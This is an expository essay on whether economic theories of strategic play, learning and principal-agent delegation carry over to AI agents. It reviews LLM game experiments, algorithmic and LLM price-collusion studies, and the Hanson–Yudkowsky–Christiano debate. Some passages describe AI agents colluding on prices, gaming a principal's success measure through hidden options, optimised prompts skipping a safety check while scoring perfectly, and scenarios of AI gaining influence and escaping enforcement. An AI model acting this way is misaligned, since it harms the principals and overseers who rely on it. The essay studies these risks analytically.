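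Level-k reasoning extends the level-1 model, in which a player picks the best reply to a level-0 opponent, one that moves at random or follows a habit. A level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, people tend to open with rock, so a level-1 player opens with paper and a level-2 player with scissors. A level-3 player opens with rock again, so an analyst can't tell a player's level from one move and has to infer it from many rounds.

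### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used an existing data set in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in games of up to 300 rounds. Each person played one of 15 computer opponents. Seven of these followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them. The researchers had four language models play 20 games against each opponent, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

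In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. Against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, this random play earns 0.67 points a round on average, while a player who had worked out the rule could earn roughly 2.6.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. They found the patterns sooner, although people who played long enough reached similar win rates. No player beat the most complicated fixed rule. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, did worse than people and won less often as the game went on. Earlier research with a ten-round version had found GPT-3.5 no better than random and GPT-4 worse than people, so some models overtook people within a few generations.

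To model how players decide, which win rates do not show, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. It started from a program that gave each move a probability of one third. Each new program could have up to ten adjustable parameters, which the researchers fitted to the choices of one kind of player. AlphaEvolve scored programs on how simple their code was and how much probability they gave to the player's actual moves in games left out of the fitting. Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best.

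They also tested an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, which kept separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. It predicted every language model much better than assuming random play, so a theory built for people was somewhat useful once refitted. The evolved programs predicted every kind of player more accurately than it did, including people. When a human theory predicts AI players poorly, it may be partly because it also describes people poorly.

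### The cross-prediction matrix

The next test used the program evolved for each kind of player to predict the choices of all the others. The results form a matrix, with a row for each set of choices and a column for each program. Each score is the typical probability that the program gave to the move the player made. An invented example shows how to read the matrix.

| Choices to predict | Program evolved for people | Program evolved for an AI |
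|---|---|---|
| People's | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| The AI's | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The human program scores higher on the AI (0.48) than on people (0.45), but only because this AI is easier to predict, so the useful comparison is within a row. For each player, the program that came from that player scores highest, which suggests the two players differ in more than their parameter values.

That inference depends on refitting. Wang and colleagues adjusted each program's parameters to the new player's choices before scoring it, whereas transfer error keeps the old parameters. If people and a language model had followed the same rule with different values of $\delta$ or $\phi$, refitting would have removed the difference. Even after refitting, though, the human program predicted the language models worse than the programs evolved for them did, and those programs predicted people worse than the human program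 did. The programs for GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models were almost interchangeable, and swapping them reduced accuracy by at most 0.017.

The method would suit other target agents, since it needs only choices from both populations and a way to search for models. However, it favours each program on the data used to evolve it. The researchers chose the programs partly by their scores on the same held-out games that appear in the matrix, and any search will pick up some quirks of its data. A good control would be to evolve two programs from separate halves of the human data and test each on the other's half. The loss of accuracy would show how much of the gap between people and AI comes from the search.

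### How the players track their opponents

All the evolved programs learned which moves worked well and predicted the opponent's next move from its past ones. None allowed for an opponent that was also predicting them, so Wang and colleagues classify both people and language models as level-1 players. The programs differed mainly in how much they recorded about the opponent. The human program kept a single count of how often the opponent played each move. The Gemini programs counted what the opponent played after each of its own previous moves, and the GPT-5.1 program did so for each pair of previous moves.

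An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so its next move can't be predicted from how often it plays each one. It can be predicted by counting which move follows rock, which is always paper. The human program can still learn to beat this opponent, because it also records which of its own moves won after particular earlier moves. Learning this way takes longer, which fits the slower learning seen in people.

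The AI programs also learned from moves the player had passed up, as experience-weighted attraction does when $\delta$ is above zero, but the human program did not. This is weak evidence that people ignore missed opportunities, because the selection rule would drop any feature that added less than 0.005 to accuracy. The feature also can't explain why some models beat people, since the program for GPT OSS 120B had it too.

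Wang and colleagues attribute the better models' win rates to their more detailed tracking of opponents, but describe the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as the actual causes of behaviour. They note that the human program describes an average player, and that experts may track opponents in more detail. When all payoffs were multiplied by ten, which changes nothing strategically, the Gemini 2.5 Flash program's accuracy fell from 0.491 to 0.462, a loss of nearly a fifth of its advantage over random guessing.

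Another, simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the language models had a fuller record of the game. Before each move, they received a written list of every earlier round, whereas people saw only the result of the last round and had to remember the rest. With a full transcript, people might well count which moves follow rock, and a model that saw only the last round might not. Giving people the transcript, or taking it away from the models, would help separate the effect of strategy from the effect of records.

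### Learning rates in three psychological tasks

The same problem affects *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study compared five language models with 360 people, mostly students aged about 19, on three standard tasks, with 120 people per task. The models date from mid-2024 to April 2025 and have all since been replaced, so the results are more useful for showing how such comparisons work than for predicting how current systems behave.

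In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, which players must learn by trial and error. All five AI models did better than people. Li and colleagues fitted a learning model equivalent to the attraction formula above with $\delta$ at zero, because players never see what the other decks would have paid. The learning model converts payoffs using a prospect-theory value function. The median estimates are below, with the share of an outcome's influence that would remain ten rounds later.

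| Player | "Learning rate" | Influence left after ten rounds | Choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 3% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 22% | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 37% | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 55% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 94% | 0.41 |

The "learning rate" is $\phi$, the share of the old score that a player carries over. The name is misleading because a higher value means a longer memory, not faster learning. Li and colleagues write that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, but in their formula people's lower value means they weighted them less evenly. The models' longer memory is unsurprising, since their prompts listed every earlier choice and result.

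Choice consistency measures how reliably a player picks the deck with the highest score. It was higher in the models than in people, but the values are hard to compare because the scores are on different scales. After twenty draws in a row from a deck, each worth one unit to the player, the deck's score is about 3.4 for the median person and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. If both had the same choice consistency, DeepSeek-R1's choices would be much less random than the person's.

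In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes. Players see how many boxes there are of each colour, pick a colour and bet between 5 and 95 percent of their points. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models adjusted much less, and the two that bet the most, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90 percent at all odds. Li and colleagues compare players with an agent that maximises expected points, which always bets 95 percent on the more common colour. But points carry over between rounds, so they grow fastest with smaller bets, as with the investor who stakes a sixth of its wealth. The best bets for growth are 20 percent at six to four and 80 percent at nine to one. By that standard, people adjusted their bets more sensibly than o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did.

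In the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches. The fitted model's parameters measure how fast a player shifts attention after being told it was right or wrong. Four of the five AI players shifted faster than people after both kinds of feedback and chose more consistently. The fifth, DeepSeek-R1, shifted more slowly than people when told it was right and faster when told it was wrong, and chose about as consistently as they did.

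The card-sorting parameters support the claim that these models learned faster than people, but the "learning rate" from the Iowa task does not. Parameters with similar names in the two tasks represent different quantities, so they can't be used interchangeably.

### Pricing algorithms and human sellers

Whether models of human play apply to AI matters for prices. Sellers of the same product can each earn more if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Laboratory studies suggest that when there are more than two sellers, people rarely keep prices high without communicating. If that holds for software, a market with three automated sellers should stay fairly competitive.

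Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and algorithms in the same market. Sixty simulated buyers each pay up to 4 for one unit and buy from the cheapest seller. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. After each round, there is a 95 percent chance of another. The competitive price is 1. If two sellers both charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A seller who drops to 3 earns 180 once, but if the rival responds by charging 1 from then on, both earn only 30 per round. A seller's expected total earnings are therefore $120/0.05 = 2{,}400$ if both keep charging 4, and $180 + 0.95 \times 30/0.05 = 750$ if the seller undercuts.

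With three sellers, the same calculation shows that a seller earns 1,600 by keeping prices high and 560 by undercutting, so high prices can still pay. But undercutting gains 100 in the first round instead of 60, and each seller has to trust two rivals.

The algorithms in Werner's study use Q-learning. They estimate the long-run profit from each price after each combination of last round's prices, and revise these estimates through trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) had shown that such algorithms learn to charge high prices without communicating. They punish a price cut for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices. Werner trained the algorithms against one another and had people play three matches, each with new rivals. The table gives average market prices.

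| Sellers | People, first match | People, third match | Q-learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

Adding a third seller lowered prices whether the sellers were people or algorithms, but the size of the effect differed. A competition authority deciding whether to let two of three sellers merge would expect prices to rise by 18 percent based on the figures for experienced people, but by 76 percent based on those for algorithms.

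The rule about people also needs qualifying, because by the third match groups of three were charging well above the competitive price, and the gap between two and three sellers was no longer statistically significant. The study had only 7 groups of three-seller markets and 10 of two-seller markets, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Markets that mix people and algorithms are harder to predict from the behaviour of either group alone. Werner selected one successful algorithm to play against people. It charges 4 if all sellers charged 4 or all charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise it almost always charges 1. When one copy played with two people, it lowered the average price to 1.32, compared with 1.86 in markets of three people, probably because the three sellers seldom chose the same price at once. With one person and two copies, the average price was 2.48. By contrast,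 Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found that prices in three-seller markets rose when one seller was a program that copied its rivals' behaviour.

People may also choose not to use such software, or may overrule it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people hand their pricing to an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high, or get its advice, which they could override. In both cases prices were lower than when people set them alone.

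High prices are not typical of learning algorithms in general, either. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other algorithms in a two-seller market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. After ten million rounds, prices were near the competitive price in 25 of the 28 pairings. Even in Werner's simulations, 53 percent of the Q-learning algorithms in three-seller markets learned to charge the competitive price when the learning settings varied widely. An analyst therefore needs to know which algorithm a seller uses and how its developer trained it.

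### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is awkward for a shop to use because it needs long training before it can set prices well, whereas a language model can start at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each saw both sellers' recent prices and wrote notes for its next turn. They could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

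Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions repeated the aim of long-run profit, total profit came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn. When the other version mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

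Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced all of an AI seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller's next price rose by about 5 percent of the markup a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting competitors lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore affected prices, though erasing the original notes may account for part of the change.

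The sellers responded fairly mildly to each other's prices. Under the first instructions, a seller lowered its price by about 10 cents after its rival's price fell by a dollar. If the rival kept its price at the lower level, the estimates imply that the seller would eventually cut its own by about 20 cents. Under the second instructions, the eventual cut would be about 3 cents. These are averages over ordinary price movements, and a deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, the responses are much weaker than those of Werner's algorithm, which dropped its price from 4 to 1 after any undercutting. A theory in which harsh retaliation keeps prices high may not describe these sellers well, even though their prices fit it.

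Their experiment had only two sellers. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both. This shows that a third seller doesn't guarantee competition among language models, though not how much difference one makes.

Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on how a seller sets up the language model. Some models set a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. When two of these competed, they kept prices high even when the cheaper seller got every buyer. Other models read only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds by assigning probabilities to a range of prices. When two of these competed, their prices gradually fell to near the competitive price.

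The researchers then changed one feature at a time, in a market where the two products differed. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, though single runs varied widely. The theory of human cartels can explain part of this, since sellers can't easily punish price cuts they don't see. It is less able to explain why a summary would lead to lower prices than a full list.

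Bichler and colleagues also built a simple model from the choices of the sellers that read summaries. In it, a seller mostly keeps its previous pricing, shifts towards prices that were recently profitable and is reluctant to try higher ones. When the sellers changed their average price noticeably, the part of the model that searches for better prices predicted the change more accurately than weighted fictitious play, a standard rule in which a player predicts its rival's price from past prices and picks the best reply. That rule is closely related to experience-weighted attraction with $\delta$ at 1. But these sellers never saw the rival's prices, so they could not have followed it. The comparison therefore shows the value of fitting a model to the target's own choices, but is weak evidence against human theories of learning. The new model also does not explain the sellers that read the full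 history and kept prices high, so even one language model may need more than one learning model.

A further objection, made in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), is that most studies pair identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, while real sellers use different models, instructions and information. The paper tests differing agents, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when sellers differ in some ways. In the markets of Bichler and colleagues, a seller that read the full history sometimes kept its price high while a rival with a different set-up repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Real markets may also give software more ways to cooperate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate and did so to collude.

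## The dispute over applying agency economics to AI

Researchers can test pricing theories on software sellers because such sellers already exist. They have much less to observe when they ask what will happen once people delegate important decisions to AI systems far more capable than themselves, so their predictions have to come from theories developed for other cases. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that established economics should be the default guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, replied that an established theory can fit every observation so far and still mislead about a new kind of mind.

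### Testing near and applying far

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog in late 2008, mostly about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. On 3 December Hanson argued that theories are much too easy to invent, so people should test them "near", on cases they know a lot about, and apply only those that pass to "far" cases.

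One of Hanson's examples was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Companies often asked whether these markets could forecast the distant future. Hanson said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time and where forecasts from other methods are available for comparison. Similarly, someone who explains the huge empty regions of space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby.

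Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". So Hanson's rule can fail in the kind of case under dispute. But untested ideas would not necessarily have done better, because an observer who had seen only earlier animals could have invented many theories about what would come next, with no way to pick the right one.

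### Several theories for one record

The next day Yudkowsky made a different objection, that familiar cases often fit more than one theory. His example was Moore's law, taken as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. The doubling might depend on how much time passes or on how much thinking chip researchers do. Human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so both theories fit the record.

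The calendar theory and the thinking theory make different predictions if the researchers are programs that run on the latest chips, so that each doubling also doubles their speed. On the calendar theory, the next three doublings take 18 months each. On the thinking theory, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 36 months. Something would interrupt that growth long before it became infinite, but the theories already differ by a factor of two on the second doubling. Data from human researchers can't be used to tell the theories apart, because the researchers' speed was the same in every observation.

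In the comments, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was asking readers to trust new, unvetted ideas. Hanson preferred ideas from fields where hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing theories with data and with each other. One example Hanson gave was a paper that adapts a standard growth model to machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that the paper modelled cheaper labour but not minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it stopped counting as vetted.

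Hanson replied that the simplest standard models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky answered that a hundred times as many people can't do what the original number could do in a hundred times as many years. This seems right, and it shows that evidence for a model of humans may not support the same model when it is applied to other agents. Combining headcount with speed causes little error when every worker is human, because human speeds differ so little. For the same reason, a good fit to human economies is no evidence that the combination works for programs that think a thousand times faster.

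Yudkowsky also complained that economists treat agents as black boxes similar to humans. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (Hanson, 2008), Hanson found this odd, since most critics say that economic models contain too little humanity. Unless they have a reason to add detail, economists assume that people live forever, know everything, make no mistakes and perfectly enforce every deal. To a first approximation, Hanson wrote, they "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human". This is a fair defence of derived models as far as the agent's reasoning goes, but enforcement is an assumption about the agent's surroundings. A very capable AI might make fewer mistakes than people do and also be harder to hold to a deal.

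### Hanson's argument from agency failures

In 2019, the dispute turned to delegation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits or the number of complaints, and those goals drift away from what people want. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) that this scenario conflicts with what economists know about agency.

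In agency economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. An agency rent is what the agent earns above the least it would accept, because the principal cannot fully observe or punish it. Hanson begins his argument by noting that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers containing the term "principal-agent". These papers identify many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, agents with no close substitutes and agents who can easily coordinate. Copying makes AI agents easy to replace, which should help the principal, but copies of one program may also coordinate well, which should make delegation harder. The list alone doesn't settle whether AI agents will be worse than human ones.

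Hanson's next premise is that nobody has found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. A commenter on a later reply to Hanson pointed out that we would also expect this if nobody had studied the question.

The most important premise is that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational, "and thus infinitely smart", and still find modest rents. If unlimited intelligence does little damage in the models, a gradual increase in intelligence should not be a disaster. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom, and doubts that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off. Rents and losses should grow roughly in proportion to the value of what people delegate, so both sides gain as AI systems do more.

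Hanson concludes that those who call the human-AI relationship radically different have the burden of arguing for that claim. He adds that even if agency problems with AI were severe, that wouldn't justify working on them so far in advance. This second point is much weaker now that companies and individuals routinely use AI agents.

### A contract and an option the principal missed

A small contract shows how the modest rents arise. A project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if it doesn't. Effort costs the agent 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pay cannot be negative. The cheapest way to obtain effort is to pay nothing for failure and a bonus $b$ for success, where

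$$0.8\,b - 10 \ge 0.4\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \ge 25.$$

With a bonus of 25, the agent's expected pay is 20. Its effort costs 10, so the agency rent is 10. The principal keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average. It would keep 70 if it could observe effort and pay only the cost of that effort, and 40 if it offered no bonus and the agent made no effort.

This contract supports much of what Hanson says. If a more skilled agent can make the effort at a cost of 5, the bonus falls to 12.50, the rent falls to 5 and the principal keeps 70. If skill instead raises the agent's chance of succeeding without effort to 0.6, the principal does best to offer no bonus and keeps 60, the same as before. Doubling every amount in the original contract doubles the rent to 20 and the principal's share to 120.

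But the model's assumptions largely determine this result. A principal who knows all of the agent's options can always offer no bonus, or not hire the agent at all. As one commenter on Hanson's post observed, a rational principal in the standard model always does at least as well as it would without delegating.

Suppose the agent has another option that the principal doesn't know about. It costs the agent nothing, guarantees success by the principal's measure, and leaves the principal 500 worse off before paying the bonus. The agent takes it, because it brings a certain 25, compared with an expected 10 from either making an effort or doing nothing. The principal loses 525 including the bonus. A smaller bonus would not have helped, because the agent prefers the new option whenever the bonus is above zero.

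The original model could not have predicted this, because it gave the agent only two options, effort and no effort. In such models, a perfectly rational agent chooses the best option from a list the economist wrote. The models hold fixed the ability to find options that other people missed, which is a large part of what we usually mean by intelligence. Hanson's premise about infinitely smart agents is therefore true only of the kind of intelligence the models represent.

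A cautious principal could allow for surprises. Let $q$ be the probability that such an option exists and that the agent finds it, and suppose that an agent with nothing to gain leaves it alone. The bonus is better than no bonus only if

$$60(1-q) - 525\,q > 40,$$

which requires $q$ to be below about 3.4 percent. The decision now depends mainly on $q$, and agency theory doesn't supply it.

### Carlier and Davidson's review

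In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined, with help from several economists, whether the literature supports Hanson. They reached a similar conclusion about options the principal doesn't foresee. Nearly all the models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they exclude this danger and can't be evidence against it.

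The economist Daniel Garrett responded to an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's version, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Garrett said it is easy to write down a model in which the principal rewards a result without knowing that a harmful action achieves it. He suggested that economists may have seen little point in studying this because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading the literature as showing that incentives to take such harmful actions cannot arise.

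Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, as a person supervising a very capable AI would be. After searching extensively and talking with contract theorists, they found two papers. Behavioural economists usually study the opposite case, such as a sophisticated firm that exploits customers' mistakes. One reader noted that the review doesn't describe how they searched, so they may have missed some papers. Even so, two is a very small share of the 234,000.

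Results in this literature also depend heavily on a model's assumptions. Carlier and Davidson quote a standard textbook on contracts, according to which there are "very few general results" about the best form of contract under hidden action. The size of AI agency rents will therefore depend on the task, how well the principal can monitor it, and how many rival agents there are. Complex, opaque tasks tend to raise rents. Competition lowers them, and copying an AI agent is much cheaper than training another worker.

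Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the scenario never required unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and the danger was that they would later use that wealth to compete or fight with people. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Agency models measure what an agent earns, but not what it does with the money. If that is what Christiano meant, Hanson's evidence about the size of rents was mostly irrelevant, although Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable.

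### Hanson's replies and Wei Dai's questions

Hanson objected in the comments that he had only said where the burden of argument should lie, and had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He also thought the criticism of assumptions was generic, because people can say of any theory that its results depend on unproven assumptions.

His best reply, on unforeseen options, was that real principals have always overlooked things, and economists build agency models to explain real relationships. If models that leave out such oversights had failed to explain a large share of actual agency problems, someone would have had good reason to improve them. He concluded that critics must either hold that oversights will be far worse with AI or accept that modelling them would be useful and do so themselves. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the most dramatic scenarios imply oversights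 on a new scale, and that this counts against those scenarios. They added that a sudden, very large gap in intelligence would naturally produce such oversights.

Christiano argued that economists would treat greater intelligence like extra information, which is known to cause agency problems. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause them, such as private knowledge of one's own effort or ability, and that smarter agents needn't have more of those kinds. He also wrote that models with a perfectly rational agent and a less rational principal exist and do not show "huge added agency rents".

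The commenter Wei Dai asked which models these were. Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". When Wei Dai said he had already searched, including in the five review papers that Hanson's post cited, Hanson suggested a narrower search and linked to three papers. A further reply pointed out that in all three, the agent was the less rational party or both were equally limited. Such models may exist, but Hanson's claim that they do doesn't support his argument without an example.

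Wei Dai also questioned Carlier and Davidson's claim that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring give agents rents, because he knew of a model with both features and no rent. This could happen in the contract above if the principal could charge the agent 10 for failure and pay it 15 for success. The agent's expected pay with effort would be $0.8 \times 15 - 0.2 \times 10 = 10$, which just covers its cost. Its expected pay without effort would be zero, so it would lose nothing by working and would earn no rent. The original rent arose because effort was hidden and pay could not be negative. Carlier and Davidson changed their text to say that AI agents could earn rents, not that they will.

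It is unclear what a negative payment would be for an AI system. Carlier and Davidson suggest replacing wages with something the system can use, such as computing time, but a system that already runs on its owner's computers may have nothing of its own to lose.

### Who enforces the contract

Stuart Armstrong responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch with three historical cases in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019). Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The regent Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. The chief administrator of the kingdom of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. On this argument, the risk from powerful AI agents depends on whether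 institutions could detect and punish their abuses.

Commenters objected that Armstrong had selected only the failures. If advisers depose child rulers no more often than adult ones, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not add much danger. Nobody in the exchange supplied the rates. Still, the examples show that an agent can take everything from a principal when nobody stops it. The usual models exclude this outcome by assuming enforcement.

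Carlier and Davidson agree that most of the literature assumes enforceable contracts. They think the assumption is reasonable as long as AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other AI systems do the enforcing. They also argue that people would soon stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. One reader doubted this, because people might accept small losses in return for large benefits, and because an agent could behave well until it was strong enough not to.

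Another reader thought legal contracts were the wrong comparison because people delegate to computers by writing software. On this view, the "contract" with an AI is whatever motives its developers give it, and it enforces itself. The software comparison is helpful, but it assumes that developers succeed in giving a system the motives they intended, and Christiano and Yudkowsky worried that they might not.

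### Agency models built for AI

Several papers from 2026 apply agency theory directly to AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that agency economics and the common law of agency offer robust frameworks for many of the problems AI agents raise. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that agency theory fits systems in which one AI assigns tasks to others. The supervising AI cannot see everything its subordinates have read or how they reached an answer, and experiments suggest that models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. Hidden information and conflicting goals are the two conditions for an agency problem, so Rauba et al. recommend economists' remedies, such as better monitoring and rewards tied to results.

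Their worked example is an employee in a gold mine who works harder for a bonus. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats whether a language model would do the same as a separate, empirical question, on the grounds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. The paper considers personal AI agents that work for someone over weeks, and its contracts include terms that few human contracts have, such as whether the agent keeps its memory.

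Other models avoid this difficulty because the agent is, in effect, a business. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses which language model to run and how many tokens, or units of text, to spend on a task. Suppose further tokens would cost 5 dollars and add 8 dollars of value. An agent that bears the full cost but receives half the value would gain only 4 dollars from spending 5, so it stops too early. The paper uses performance data from six pairs of models to calculate the best share for the principal to offer. When simple learning algorithms played the principal and the agent, they settled close to the predicted contracts. The theory succeeded here, but with agents designed to seek higher payoffs.

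*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats the companies that sell access to models as the agents. If a customer can cheaply check which model a company used, the hidden-action problem disappears. Checking usually reduces the company's profit, but it can benefit both sides. In one experiment, the most capable and expensive model became worth paying for only when the customer could check. Monitoring plays the same role here as in the literature on human agents, because the customer knows what to look for.

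The case that Carlier and Davidson found missing is still rare. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) gives the principal and the agent different beliefs about how the world works, but the principal's are correct and the agent's are mistaken. The principal also has a finite list of the mistaken beliefs the agent might hold, and offers contracts that help reveal which ones it does. A person supervising a more capable AI would be in the opposite position, because the AI would understand the world better than the person did.

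### Do language models respond to private incentives?

Phelps and Ranson tested this in 2023 with a shopping task, in an early experiment that a commenter described under Hanson's 2019 post. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's wishes, but GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more than GPT-4 when the experimenters changed who knew what. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran a much more precise test on recent models, based on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams. The theory predicts that people will neglect work that benefits the team if the burden falls on them and they get little of the credit.

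Each of two agents has a decision to make, and one of its options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can look up which one. An agent can answer an easy question for a private reward of 0.35, or give up that reward, pay a fee $k$ and look up the danger for its partner. In the most controlled version, a script plays the partner, so the team succeeds if the agent looks up the danger and fails otherwise. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share $\alpha$ of it. Looking up the danger therefore pays for the agent only if

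$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

With a fee of 0.10, the agent should help if its share is above 0.45. With a smaller share, it loses by helping, although the team still gains 1 at a cost of 0.45.

Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three models switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they looked up the danger when doing so would leave them 0.05 worse off overall, make no difference, or leave them 0.05 better off.

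| Model | Loss of 0.05 | No difference | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Holmström's theory closely predicts the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron near the switching point. It fits Opus less well. Opus helped in 46 percent of all the decisions where helping was a private loss, but in only 15 percent of those where the loss was smallest, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. Self-interest doesn't predict this, and an analyst who measured only where Opus switches would have missed it.

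In the scripted version, Fable 5 hardly followed the theory, and helped in 98 percent of the decisions where helping left it worse off. It understood the payoffs perfectly, and its written reasons sometimes acknowledged the loss but put the partner's safety first. But in the full game, where another copy of the model played the partner, Fable looked up the danger in 56 percent of cases when doing so was free, 6 percent when the fee was 0.15 and none when it was 0.40. An analyst who classed Fable as selfless from the scripted version would have predicted its behaviour in the full game badly.

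The experiment also gave the models their payoffs as part of the task, so it shows how closely a model follows an assigned interest. Agency theory is mainly about interests the agent already has.

In another part of the study, Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions so that they scored higher. Team success for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22 percent to 100 percent, but the model went from looking up the danger in 51 percent of cases to almost never doing so. In this version of the game, the unsafe option was always the one that appeared most valuable, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, and to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one. Malenfant had built in the pattern deliberately, but the result still resembles the contract with the missing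 option, because the system reached 100 percent measured success without doing the safety check that the score was supposed to reward.

### An economist's case that AI is different

Economists no longer agree that standard agency theory is the right default. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton told central bankers in August 2026 that delegating to AI is more than a modern version of the familiar agency problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), the standard theory assumes that both sides describe the world in the same terms, even if one knows more facts. An AI agent may use concepts that people cannot translate, yet understand people rather well from their writing.

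Brunnermeier contrasts AI agents with human ones. A human agent hides its effort or ability, but an AI's decision rule is itself hidden. Human agents shirk, whereas AIs fail because their designers specified their goals incompletely. Auditing a human agent produces evidence that the principal can interpret, but auditing an AI may not. Contracts can induce people to reveal what they know, but an AI's account of its reasons may come from the same opaque process as its decision.

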